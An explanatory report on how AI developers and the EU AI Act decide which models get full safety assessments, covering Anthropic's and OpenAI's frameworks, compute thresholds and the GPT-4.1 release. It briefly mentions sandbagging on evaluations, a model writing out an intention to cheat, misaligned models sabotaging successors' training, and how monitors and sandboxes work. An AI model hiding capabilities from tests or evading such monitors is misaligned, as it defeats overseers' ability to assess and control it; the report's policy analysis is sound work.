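# How AI developers divide oversight between systems they judge dangerous and systems they judge low-threat

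## What does it mean to judge an AI system low-threat?

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test those models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards and monitor how people use them. They cannot do this equally thoroughly for every system, because a large developer keeps several models in service at once, changes them often and runs many experiments on unreleased versions. They put most of their effort into the systems they think could do grave harm, especially frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available, and less into the systems they judge low-threat.

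A threat rating is a developer's judgement of how much harm an AI system could cause, and it determines how much oversight attention the system gets. Oversight attention is the testing, safeguards, monitoring, human review and security work that the developer devotes to the system. Some ratings are formal, documented findings by a committee. Others are just an engineer's assumption that a test machine without an internet connection can do no damage.

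Developers base formal ratings on safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic (2026). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) now has a Preparedness Framework for its own handling of the most serious risks and a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the law.

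These policies centre on the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must take stronger measures. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company began rewriting in August 2026, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each field of danger. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model can fall well short of that and still help a fraudster or give bad medical advice, so "low-threat" in the frameworks' sense does not mean "harmless". Both companies handle lesser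 harms through other rules.

### What oversight consists of, and what it costs

To judge whether a system is low-threat, developers first test it. OpenAI separates "scalable evaluations", automated tests that serve as proxies for a dangerous ability, from "deep dives", in which experts deliberately attack the model, outside assessors examine it, or scientists run laboratory trials. The automated tests mostly need computing power, while deep dives need skilled people and time. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, took 11 weeks to investigate how far Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic has also supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, and concedes that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

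Once a model is in use, part of the oversight falls to classifiers, smaller automated systems that scan the model's inputs or outputs and flag or block prohibited content. On its running page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes a four-layer design from October 2024: access controls, classifiers that filter in real time, slower classifiers that check the output afterwards, and a procedure for patching newly found jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Real-time filtering can delay answers, so Anthropic planned to score each answer while the model was still producing it. For the slower check, a small, inexpensive model would scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a more advanced one. The design gives suspicious conversations closer scrutiny, just as Anthropic gives closer scrutiny to models it judges more dangerous.

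Live monitoring can stop an action before or while it happens. After-the-fact monitoring reviews stored records once a run has ended, when it is too late to prevent any harm it discovers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the two separately, with automated offline review under one heading and "blocking interventions", such as code review and classifiers that halt an action, under another. Both can use a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Monitoring the reasoning works best when the model spells out what it is about to do, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat.

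Monitoring at this depth takes a lot of computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Overhead of that size gives a developer good reason to ask whether its small models need the same monitoring as its most dangerous one.

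Human review is the most limited part of oversight because reviewers' hours do not grow with the number of conversations. People decide the edge cases that classifiers escalate, read proposed code changes, and sit on bodies such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what safeguards a model needs.

Security work mainly protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The plans on Anthropic's updates page included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeping offices for surveillance devices. Costs rise steeply at the highest levels of security. Anthropic reports that it put its third safety level, ASL-3, into effect at reasonable cost, but it also cites the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest standard on its own security scale as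 "currently not possible".

Published reports also take staff time. A developer publishes a model's safety tests and their results in a system card, usually at release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires the company to produce a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its models together and presents its argument about the overall level of risk, taking safeguards into account.

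The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Reviewers can only check records that the company has kept, so deeper after-the-fact monitoring encourages companies to store more of what users type, for longer. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. This suggests that retention limits constrain what its monitors can catch, though the announcement contains no estimate of how much.

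Delay may be the drawback of oversight that developers feel most. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its new safety requirements slow the pace of model releases. Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Developers would not accept such delays for every minor revision of a cheap model.

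### What a threat rating is a judgement about

A threat rating combines judgements about what the system can do, what it tends to do, and what it can reach. Its reach covers the tools it can use, its internet connection, the files and accounts it can access, and the people who can give it instructions.

Some thresholds, such as Anthropic's for weapons, depend only on a system's abilities. Others also depend on how the system is used and what it can access. Anthropic's 2026 policy describes a danger from misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" but only "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and for subterfuge. A moderately capable model with broad access to a company's servers could therefore meet the description when a more capable model without such access does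 not. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors.

The harm an AI system can do depends on both its ability and what it can reach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) designates Astra as the first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It explains that "with the right tools and access" the model can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without a human directing each step. In a setting without those tools, Astra would still have the ability but could do less harm there.

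A developer can therefore argue for a low rating in more than one way. OpenAI lists claims that a company might make to show that a model will not cause severe harm of its own accord. The company might claim that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, that it reliably acts on human values or follows instructions, or that the system built around it leaves it without the channels to act. Any of these could be enough if it were certain, but none is. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, since users later find better ways to get work out of a model. Good conduct in a test may not carry over to ordinary use, and OpenAI names "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under evaluation than in real conditions, as a subject for research. A barrier around a model may also fail if it is badly built.

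Neither framework has a "low" category. OpenAI removed the terms "low" and "medium" in April 2025, explaining that they played no operational role. A model can now only be found not to be High, and OpenAI's advisory group may reach that conclusion when automated tests show no cause for concern. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead required staff to show that a model was sufficiently far below the thresholds. If they could not, the company would treat the model as having crossed them. Anthropic's rule is safer when tests are poor, because uncertainty leads to stricter treatment, but it is also harder to apply. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that those tests did not establish that the risk was high.

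Competent people can interpret the same evidence differently. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), outside reviewers with access to extensive non-public data agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which was meant to signal that AI was starting to automate AI research. These opinions are compatible because a model can cross the threshold before it is likely to cause a catastrophe. But METR and Anthropic differed about the threshold, and the amount of oversight may depend on whether a model has crossed it.

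### Models, updates and settings

Developers attach these ratings to different kinds of object, and confusion between them causes trouble.

The simplest thing to judge low-threat is a model. Suppose a company has found that a large model falls below the High threshold in OpenAI's framework, and then trains a small, cheap model to imitate it, a process called distillation. Under the framework, the small model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have jumped. This is sensible because a smaller copy rarely outperforms the original. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report similarly gives little space to most models. Its chapter on misalignment runs to more than sixty pages, and the section headed "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2" takes up about one of them.

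A developer might update a chatbot already in service by retraining it to sound warmer and less stiff. Nobody expects this to improve the model's knowledge of chemistry, and OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates only when they produce unexpectedly significant increases in capability. The rating "minor" is then correct about what the model can do, but it doesn't cover how the model tends to behave, which is what a change of tone alters.

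A setting is the environment in which a model runs. The standard example of a supposedly safe setting is a sealed test environment, usually a sandbox, which restricts what a program inside it can access on a computer system. OpenAI describes three barriers around its training runs: sandboxes limit the model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the cluster of machines off from the internet. A developer that trusts the barriers may rate the setting low-threat even if the model inside is the most capable it has built. OpenAI stopped relying on sandboxing alone for highly capable models after an incident in July 2026.

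Settings also differ in who can use the system. In October 2024, according to its policy's changelog, Anthropic began to allow different safeguards for different groups of users. Under its ASL-3 standard, a system open to the general public had to withstand intensive attack by testers, while a combination of access controls and monitoring was enough for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers. The same model could therefore have a different rating in each setting, and moving it between settings would make the earlier rating out of date even if the model had not changed. OpenAI accounts for this by treating a significant change in deployment conditions, such as releasing a model's weights, as a reason to apply its framework again.

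### The case for proportion, and the condition it rests on

Anthropic made the fullest argument for matching safeguards to a model's risks in 2025. It said this approach lets it "allocate resources efficiently" by applying the strictest protections to the models that pose the most risk and allowing lower-risk systems more flexibility. The policy was also meant to avoid hindering useful work without improving safety. OpenAI reasons similarly. It sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size. Because it now releases models more often, it also wants automated tests that can keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them.

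Anthropic's experience lends this some support. The company at first required a comprehensive assessment every three months, and found that the schedule led its teams to run evaluations frequently at the expense of running them thoroughly or improving the methods. One round finished three days late, and the company judged the results better for it, because staff had used the time to improve elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months. This account deserves some caution because it comes from a developer that relaxed its own rule, but it is plausible that giving every model equal attention can mean evaluating the most important ones less thoroughly.

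The argument holds only if the ratings are roughly right. A model somewhat more capable than its developer thinks still needs only the same safeguards if it is below the next threshold, so the margin below that threshold matters most. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and the point of danger. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the right size. A developer that cannot measure its margin can still use judgment, but Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that ruling out one of its research-automation thresholds had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

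The developer must also revise the rating when things change. From the start, Anthropic described its approach as "iterative" as well as proportional, meaning that it would measure its models regularly and adjust the safeguards to match. However, a low rating leads the developer to collect less of the evidence that could overturn it. A company that does little testing of a model and samples few of its records will learn of its mistakes late, or from somebody else. Outside review could make up for this, but the firm obligation to seek it also depends on a rating. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that the company itself has concluded is past the threshold for automated research. For models below that threshold, the company may still invite reviewers, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has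 oversight powers over the policy, can require a review.

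## How do developers decide which models get a full assessment?

A full assessment is the complete set of dangerous-capability tests that a safety framework prescribes. It can take weeks of expert work, so developers want to run one only when a model may have gained dangerous abilities since the last round. They often judge this by comparing the new model with an older one they have already examined. The comparison takes little work, but its result depends on how well they tested the older model and how large a difference they think is worth investigating.

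### Anthropic's rule from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic adopted an unusually exact rule of this kind in October 2024 and kept it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026. The company first did a preliminary assessment of each new model, and of models already in service where needed, to determine whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a "comprehensive assessment". If it was not, Anthropic did not have to test it further.

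A model qualified for a comprehensive assessment if its results on automated tests in risk-relevant fields had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out its abilities had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, could order an assessment even when neither condition applied.

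Effective compute accounts for both the computing power used in training and improvements in training methods. If a new model does as well on coding and science tests as its predecessor would have done with four times the training computation, its effective compute is four times as high, even if most of the gain came from a better method. Anthropic acknowledged that measuring effective compute was an open research question and that the company might replace the metric.

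Staff always compared a model with the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment, so a developer could not avoid the rule just by improving its models in small steps. If each successor to an assessed model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would have about 3.4 times the effective compute of the assessed model and would not need further tests. The fourth would have about 5.1 times as much and would need them.

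But the rule let an unassessed model get almost fourfold ahead of the last assessed one, so the rule was safe only if the assessed model was more than fourfold below the point of danger. The sixfold buffer that Anthropic dropped in 2024 would have ensured this, since a model just short of the fourfold trigger would still have had a margin of about 1.5-fold. Without the buffer, the policy set no minimum gap below the threshold. Staff instead made informal forecasts of how much a model's results would improve before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

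The six-month condition was meant to catch improvements that effective compute could miss. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but a model can also improve later through fine-tuning, better prompts or software that lets it use tools. The company had no precise measure of those gains, so it used elapsed time instead. Elapsed time is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how much a model has improved. If a new fine-tuning method produced a large improvement in two months, a comprehensive assessment might have depended on the officer's discretion.

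Weak testing could also make a model look less capable than it was. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and began tracking such gaps.

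### What a comprehensive assessment had to show

Once a model had triggered a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic's staff had to show that it was unlikely to reach any relevant capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The company considered a technique widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. It left a safety margin because a customer might fine-tune the model, or a thief might steal and improve it, in the months after testing.

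Anthropic's staff first mapped the most likely and most serious ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and had to argue convincingly that they had not overlooked a substantial danger. Tests then had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. If the model did badly, staff had to check that the cause was its limited abilities and not a flawed test. They also had to assume that an attacker might jailbreak or steal the model, so they tested versions without the safety training that can hide a model's abilities. Ideally, the company would finish all this and reach a decision within about a month.

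The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence placed the model sufficiently far below the thresholds. If it did, the model kept the company's baseline safeguards. If not, Anthropic had to apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not also need the next level. The two executives made the final decision to release the model, but had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Although an exact trigger started the process, "sufficiently" had no numerical definition, which made the decision inexact.

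Even within a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic treated dangers differently. For automated AI research, it could rule out both of its thresholds simply by showing that a model could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It set no threshold for cyberattacks but promised to keep assessing the capability, with tests either before or after release. It left persuasion out of its commitments because it thought the capability was not well enough understood.

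As it became harder to rule out that its models had crossed its research thresholds, Anthropic promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had determined that the model did not cross the relevant research threshold. The promise brought extra scrutiny without requiring Anthropic to settle first whether a model had crossed a threshold, though Anthropic still decided which models "clearly" exceeded Opus 4.5.

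### Anthropic's current rule

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company admitted that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its biological tests, for example, had been inconclusive.

The rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, deal mainly with which risks the company must analyse in public. Each Risk Report must cover every model available to the public on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must present evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, but it may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. The company's main choice is therefore how deeply to examine each model. The policy no longer contains the fourfold trigger or the six-month clock.

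When only Anthropic's own staff use a model, the company must include it in a Risk Report if it has determined that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this applies to any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Skill with biological weapons does not bring an internal model into scope. That makes some sense because the public cannot query the model, but someone who stole it could still use that skill.

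The August 2026 Risk Report included one unreleased system, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it does not plan to release. Staff nevertheless used Model 2 heavily for coding and other work. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic considered Model 2 only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A slightly more capable model may not be significantly riskier, so it is unclear whether the policy required Anthropic to include Model 2. Anthropic may also add models voluntarily.

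The same explainer gives the report's coverage date as 15 July, before the release of Opus 5. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, the last day the 30-day limit allowed. The company had introduced the coverage date that July so that staff could produce a thorough report without having to add very recent developments at short notice. As a result, a model released just days after the coverage date can be left out until the next report, months later.

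A separate rule covers strong models that arrive between reports. If Anthropic releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. The analysis might explain how the model's capabilities and tendencies change earlier conclusions. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days from that determination to publish.

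The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly." The comparison has also become easier to satisfy in one respect, because an analysis in a system card can now establish a new baseline. Under the earlier policy, only a comprehensive assessment could. If Anthropic publishes a short analysis of each slightly better model, it can compare the next model with the most recent one. A long series of small improvements might then never produce a "significant" difference in any one comparison, although readers would have at least some analysis of each model.

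### When the threshold concerns the company's progress

The current threshold for automated AI research is difficult to apply to a single model. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research. For the acceleration test, the company must observe or expect progress at double its normal rate. This means fitting two years of normal progress into one, not merely making each researcher twice as productive. In Anthropic's example, better methods and more computing power together produce a ninefold improvement in a normal year, so doubling the rate would produce an improvement of about 81-fold (nine times nine).

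Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its conclusions in November seem to contradict each other. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing from the next day in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

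As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. But Anthropic has a firm duty to obtain outside review only if a model has crossed this threshold, which GovAI calls a very high bar. If the company attributes the crossing to models that do not yet exist, it could argue that none of its current models requires the review. Anthropic already allows outside reviewers to examine its work, so the argument may never matter.

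### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers a deployment, whether new or updated, if the system could plausibly reach one of the capability thresholds and existing safeguards do not already deal with the risk. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also includes any agentic system (one that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use it.

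OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems' ability to improve AI. In each field, a model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while a model at the Critical level could open up new ones. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the whole process without human intervention if connected to the right equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

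OpenAI staff first run automated tests and check whether the scores reach preset levels that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation. OpenAI's leadership then decides what to do with the group's recommendations. A model with worrying scores can avoid the High designation if the group finds the rest of the evidence reassuring. The group can also treat a model as High when the evidence is incomplete.

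The framework's exemption for updates and distilled models ends only when their capabilities jump. This is circular, because OpenAI may need to examine an update closely to notice the unexpected gain that would require a closer look. Inexpensive automated tests can help if they measure the right ability. The company also has to decide when a chance is "plausible", when an increase is "significant" and, above all, which models are frontier models. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, which may change these rules.

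### How other developers sort their models

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI took different approaches in the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses early-warning tests meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta starts from particular catastrophes and considers whether a model would make one possible. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* sets numerical limits on how a model may behave on selected benchmarks. The table compares these rules with the Anthropic and OpenAI rules described above.

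| Developer and date of rules | What calls for closer examination | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model significantly more capable, or an internal model significantly riskier, than those already analysed | What counts as "significantly"; how to group similar models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a High or Critical threshold | Which models are frontier models; which gains are unexpected |
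| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A result that reaches the alert level on an early-warning test | How often to test; how early the alert should sound |
| Meta, February 2025 | A frontier model that might enable one of the listed catastrophes | Which scenarios to study; how much the model contributes to them |
| xAI, August 2025 | Benchmark results outside the stated limits | Which benchmarks to use; which models to test |

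The numerical limits in xAI's framework are less strict than they look. One requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on subjects such as biological weapons. This measures whether the model refuses, which is useful to know before release, but a model can refuse nearly every such query and still have dangerous knowledge. Google DeepMind's alert measures ability more directly, but it works only if the company tests often enough, because a model could cross both the alert threshold and the dangerous level between two rounds of testing.

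### GPT-4.1, the model that was "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, to software developers on 14 April 2025. The company promoted the models' improved coding and handling of very long documents but did not publish a system card. The next day, TechCrunch, a technology news site, asked why. A spokesperson answered that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

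Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing what safety testing a company has done. He noted that developers publish them voluntarily, so each company decides when to release one. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more important, since a more sophisticated model can pose greater risks.

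OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that the model introduced no new modalities, such as sound or video, and no new ways of interacting with a model. He also wrote that it was no more intelligent than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, and concluded that the safety considerations were substantial but different from those for a frontier model.

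This argument is reasonable for the worst dangers. If o3 was more capable in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI had examined it thoroughly, a weaker model would probably add little to the risk of catastrophe. But OpenAI did not release o3 and its system card until 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1, so outsiders could not use o3's card to check the reasoning when GPT-4.1 came out. "More intelligent overall" is also a loose standard, because a model can be weaker in general and still better at one dangerous task. GPT-4.1's main selling point was coding, which is relevant to cyberattacks.

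The comparison with o3 also had little to do with how GPT-4.1 tended to behave. Later that April, TechCrunch reported on about 1,000 simulated test cases run by SplxAI, a company that looks for security flaws in AI systems. SplxAI found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. The company attributed this to GPT-4.1's preference for explicit instructions, since it is hard to list everything a model should not do. Although SplxAI sells such testing and its findings do not suggest a catastrophic risk, they suggest that a model less capable than the most advanced ones can still behave worse than its predecessor in ways that a system card might have revealed.

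OpenAI published safety results for GPT-4.1 on 14 May, a month after developers had begun using the model. The results appeared on its new Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page that compares models on harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors and the handling of conflicting instructions. The page left out the biological, cyber and self-improvement tests that are central to the Preparedness Framework, so readers could not use it to judge whether OpenAI had been right to treat GPT-4.1 as a lesser concern.

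### Smaller models in the same family

Developers often release several sizes of a model together and must choose how much to report about each. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a family of fast models and slower "thinking" models, with smaller versions of both. The main text concentrates on gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, and an appendix contains the evaluations of the other variants.

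This arrangement saves repetition and makes the strongest models' results easier to find, but it may not reflect how much people use each model. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT switched users to a mini version after they reached their limit for the larger models, so many conversations could take place with a model that the system card covers more briefly. The stronger model is the natural priority for severe misuse, but the number of users also matters for everyday failures such as bad medical advice, and a small, cheap model may have more users.

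Anthropic published a separate system card for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. The company found that the model posed only limited risks in helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released Haiku 4.5 under the ASL-2 standard, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed ASL-3. Haiku 4.5 also showed a lower rate of misaligned behaviour than Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's automated alignment tests. Anthropic therefore based the low rating on tests of Haiku itself as well as on its place in the model family. Those tests are stronger evidence than an inference from a larger model, but Anthropic still chose them and decided how far below the threshold Haiku had to be.

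## When does the law allow a model to be examined less?

Developers decide which models to examine most closely, but in the European Union the AI Act first sorts models into two tiers, mainly by how much computation went into training them. The Act does not require developers to assess lower-tier models for catastrophic risks. An upper-tier model can qualify for a lighter assessment if it closely resembles one that has already passed.

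### The two tiers in the European Union

The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model on the EU market. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition of the code that helps companies comply with the Act, lists their developers' duties. Developers must keep technical documentation up to date, keep old versions for ten years, and give information on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model, normally within 14 days of a request, and have a copyright policy. None of these duties involves testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and most free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation rules.

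The upper tier is for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and that is serious enough to have a significant impact on the EU market. Because this definition is hard to apply directly, the Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, equated that threshold with the scale of GPT-4 or greater in his talk *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025).

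The upper tier has much heavier duties, which the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in its chapter on safety and security. A company that signs it agrees to adopt a safety framework and to assess each model for at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also protect the model's weights, report serious incidents and, before release, send the AI Office a Model Report, which is similar to a system card.

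Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules took effect for new models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

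### Why the law counts computation

A compute threshold is easy to apply, even for a regulator with few technical staff, because it needs no expert judgement. A developer can estimate the training computation from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, so it knows before training starts which tier the model is likely to fall into. Dangerous-capability tests can only be run once a model exists, and they can miss abilities that better prompting would reveal. A model could also deliberately underperform on those tests, but doing so would not lower its training computation.

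Training computation measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do, and better methods keep raising the capability that developers get from each unit of computation. If those methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a level that takes 2 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 next year and 5 × 10^24 the year after, which is below the Act's threshold. The later model would be just as dangerous, but the Act would no longer presume that it posed a systemic risk. Anthropic's measure of effective compute was meant to account for such improvements, but a regulator would find it much harder to check than a count of operations.

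The threshold will also become too strict as developers spend more on training, because many models that are no longer near the frontier will cross 10^25. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter raised this problem in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the upper tier's duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would be above the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider updating the threshold, taking capabilities into account, and giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

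According to Campos, the chairs publicly suggested moving the threshold to 10^26. A tenfold increase would leave the AI Office with fewer models to supervise, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models that are dangerous for their size. No single threshold can both limit the number of supervised models and catch these efficient ones. Computation works better as a first filter, with capability tests to correct its mistakes, although the filter was appealing because it avoided the cost and uncertainty of such tests.

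### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

The Code also allows less scrutiny within the upper tier. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. The developer compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, so a new model might qualify on the risk of biological weapons but not on the risk of cyberattacks.

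Normally, the developer must have put the reference model through the full risk assessment, found its risks acceptable, and given the AI Office its Model Report. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company knows this about its own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

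However, a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment. This means companies don't have to reassess every old model, but it also lets them compare new models with ones that may have been poorly tested. For example, OpenAI could use GPT-4.1, which came out three months before the Code, as a reference if the company had no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks were unacceptable.

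The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- After looking for ways the model could cause harm, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario from those for the reference model.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
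- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think it has grown.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. These conditions are broader than OpenAI's rule for updates, because a change in how a model tends to behave can also disqualify it, whereas OpenAI's rule concerns only unexpected jumps in capability. But the last condition covers only known differences, and a developer that tests a model's behaviour lightly will find fewer of them.

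### What the developer no longer has to do

Similarly safe models are mainly exempt from outside scrutiny. For most upper-tier models, independent evaluators must test the model as well as the company's own staff. The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most of these evaluations, so skipping them can remove about a month of expert work. After release, the company would ordinarily also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A similarly safe model requires neither the testing nor the access. The Code also usually requires developers to publish summaries of their framework and Model Report when they are needed to reduce risks, but the Future of Life Institute says this does not apply to similarly safe models.

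| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier | Upper tier, similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and copyright policy | Yes, with an open-source exception for documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and Model Report | No | Yes | Yes, reusing earlier work that still applies |
| Testing by outside evaluators | No | Yes, unless none can be found | No |
| Free access for evaluators after release | No | Yes | No |
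| Published summaries | No | Where necessary | No |

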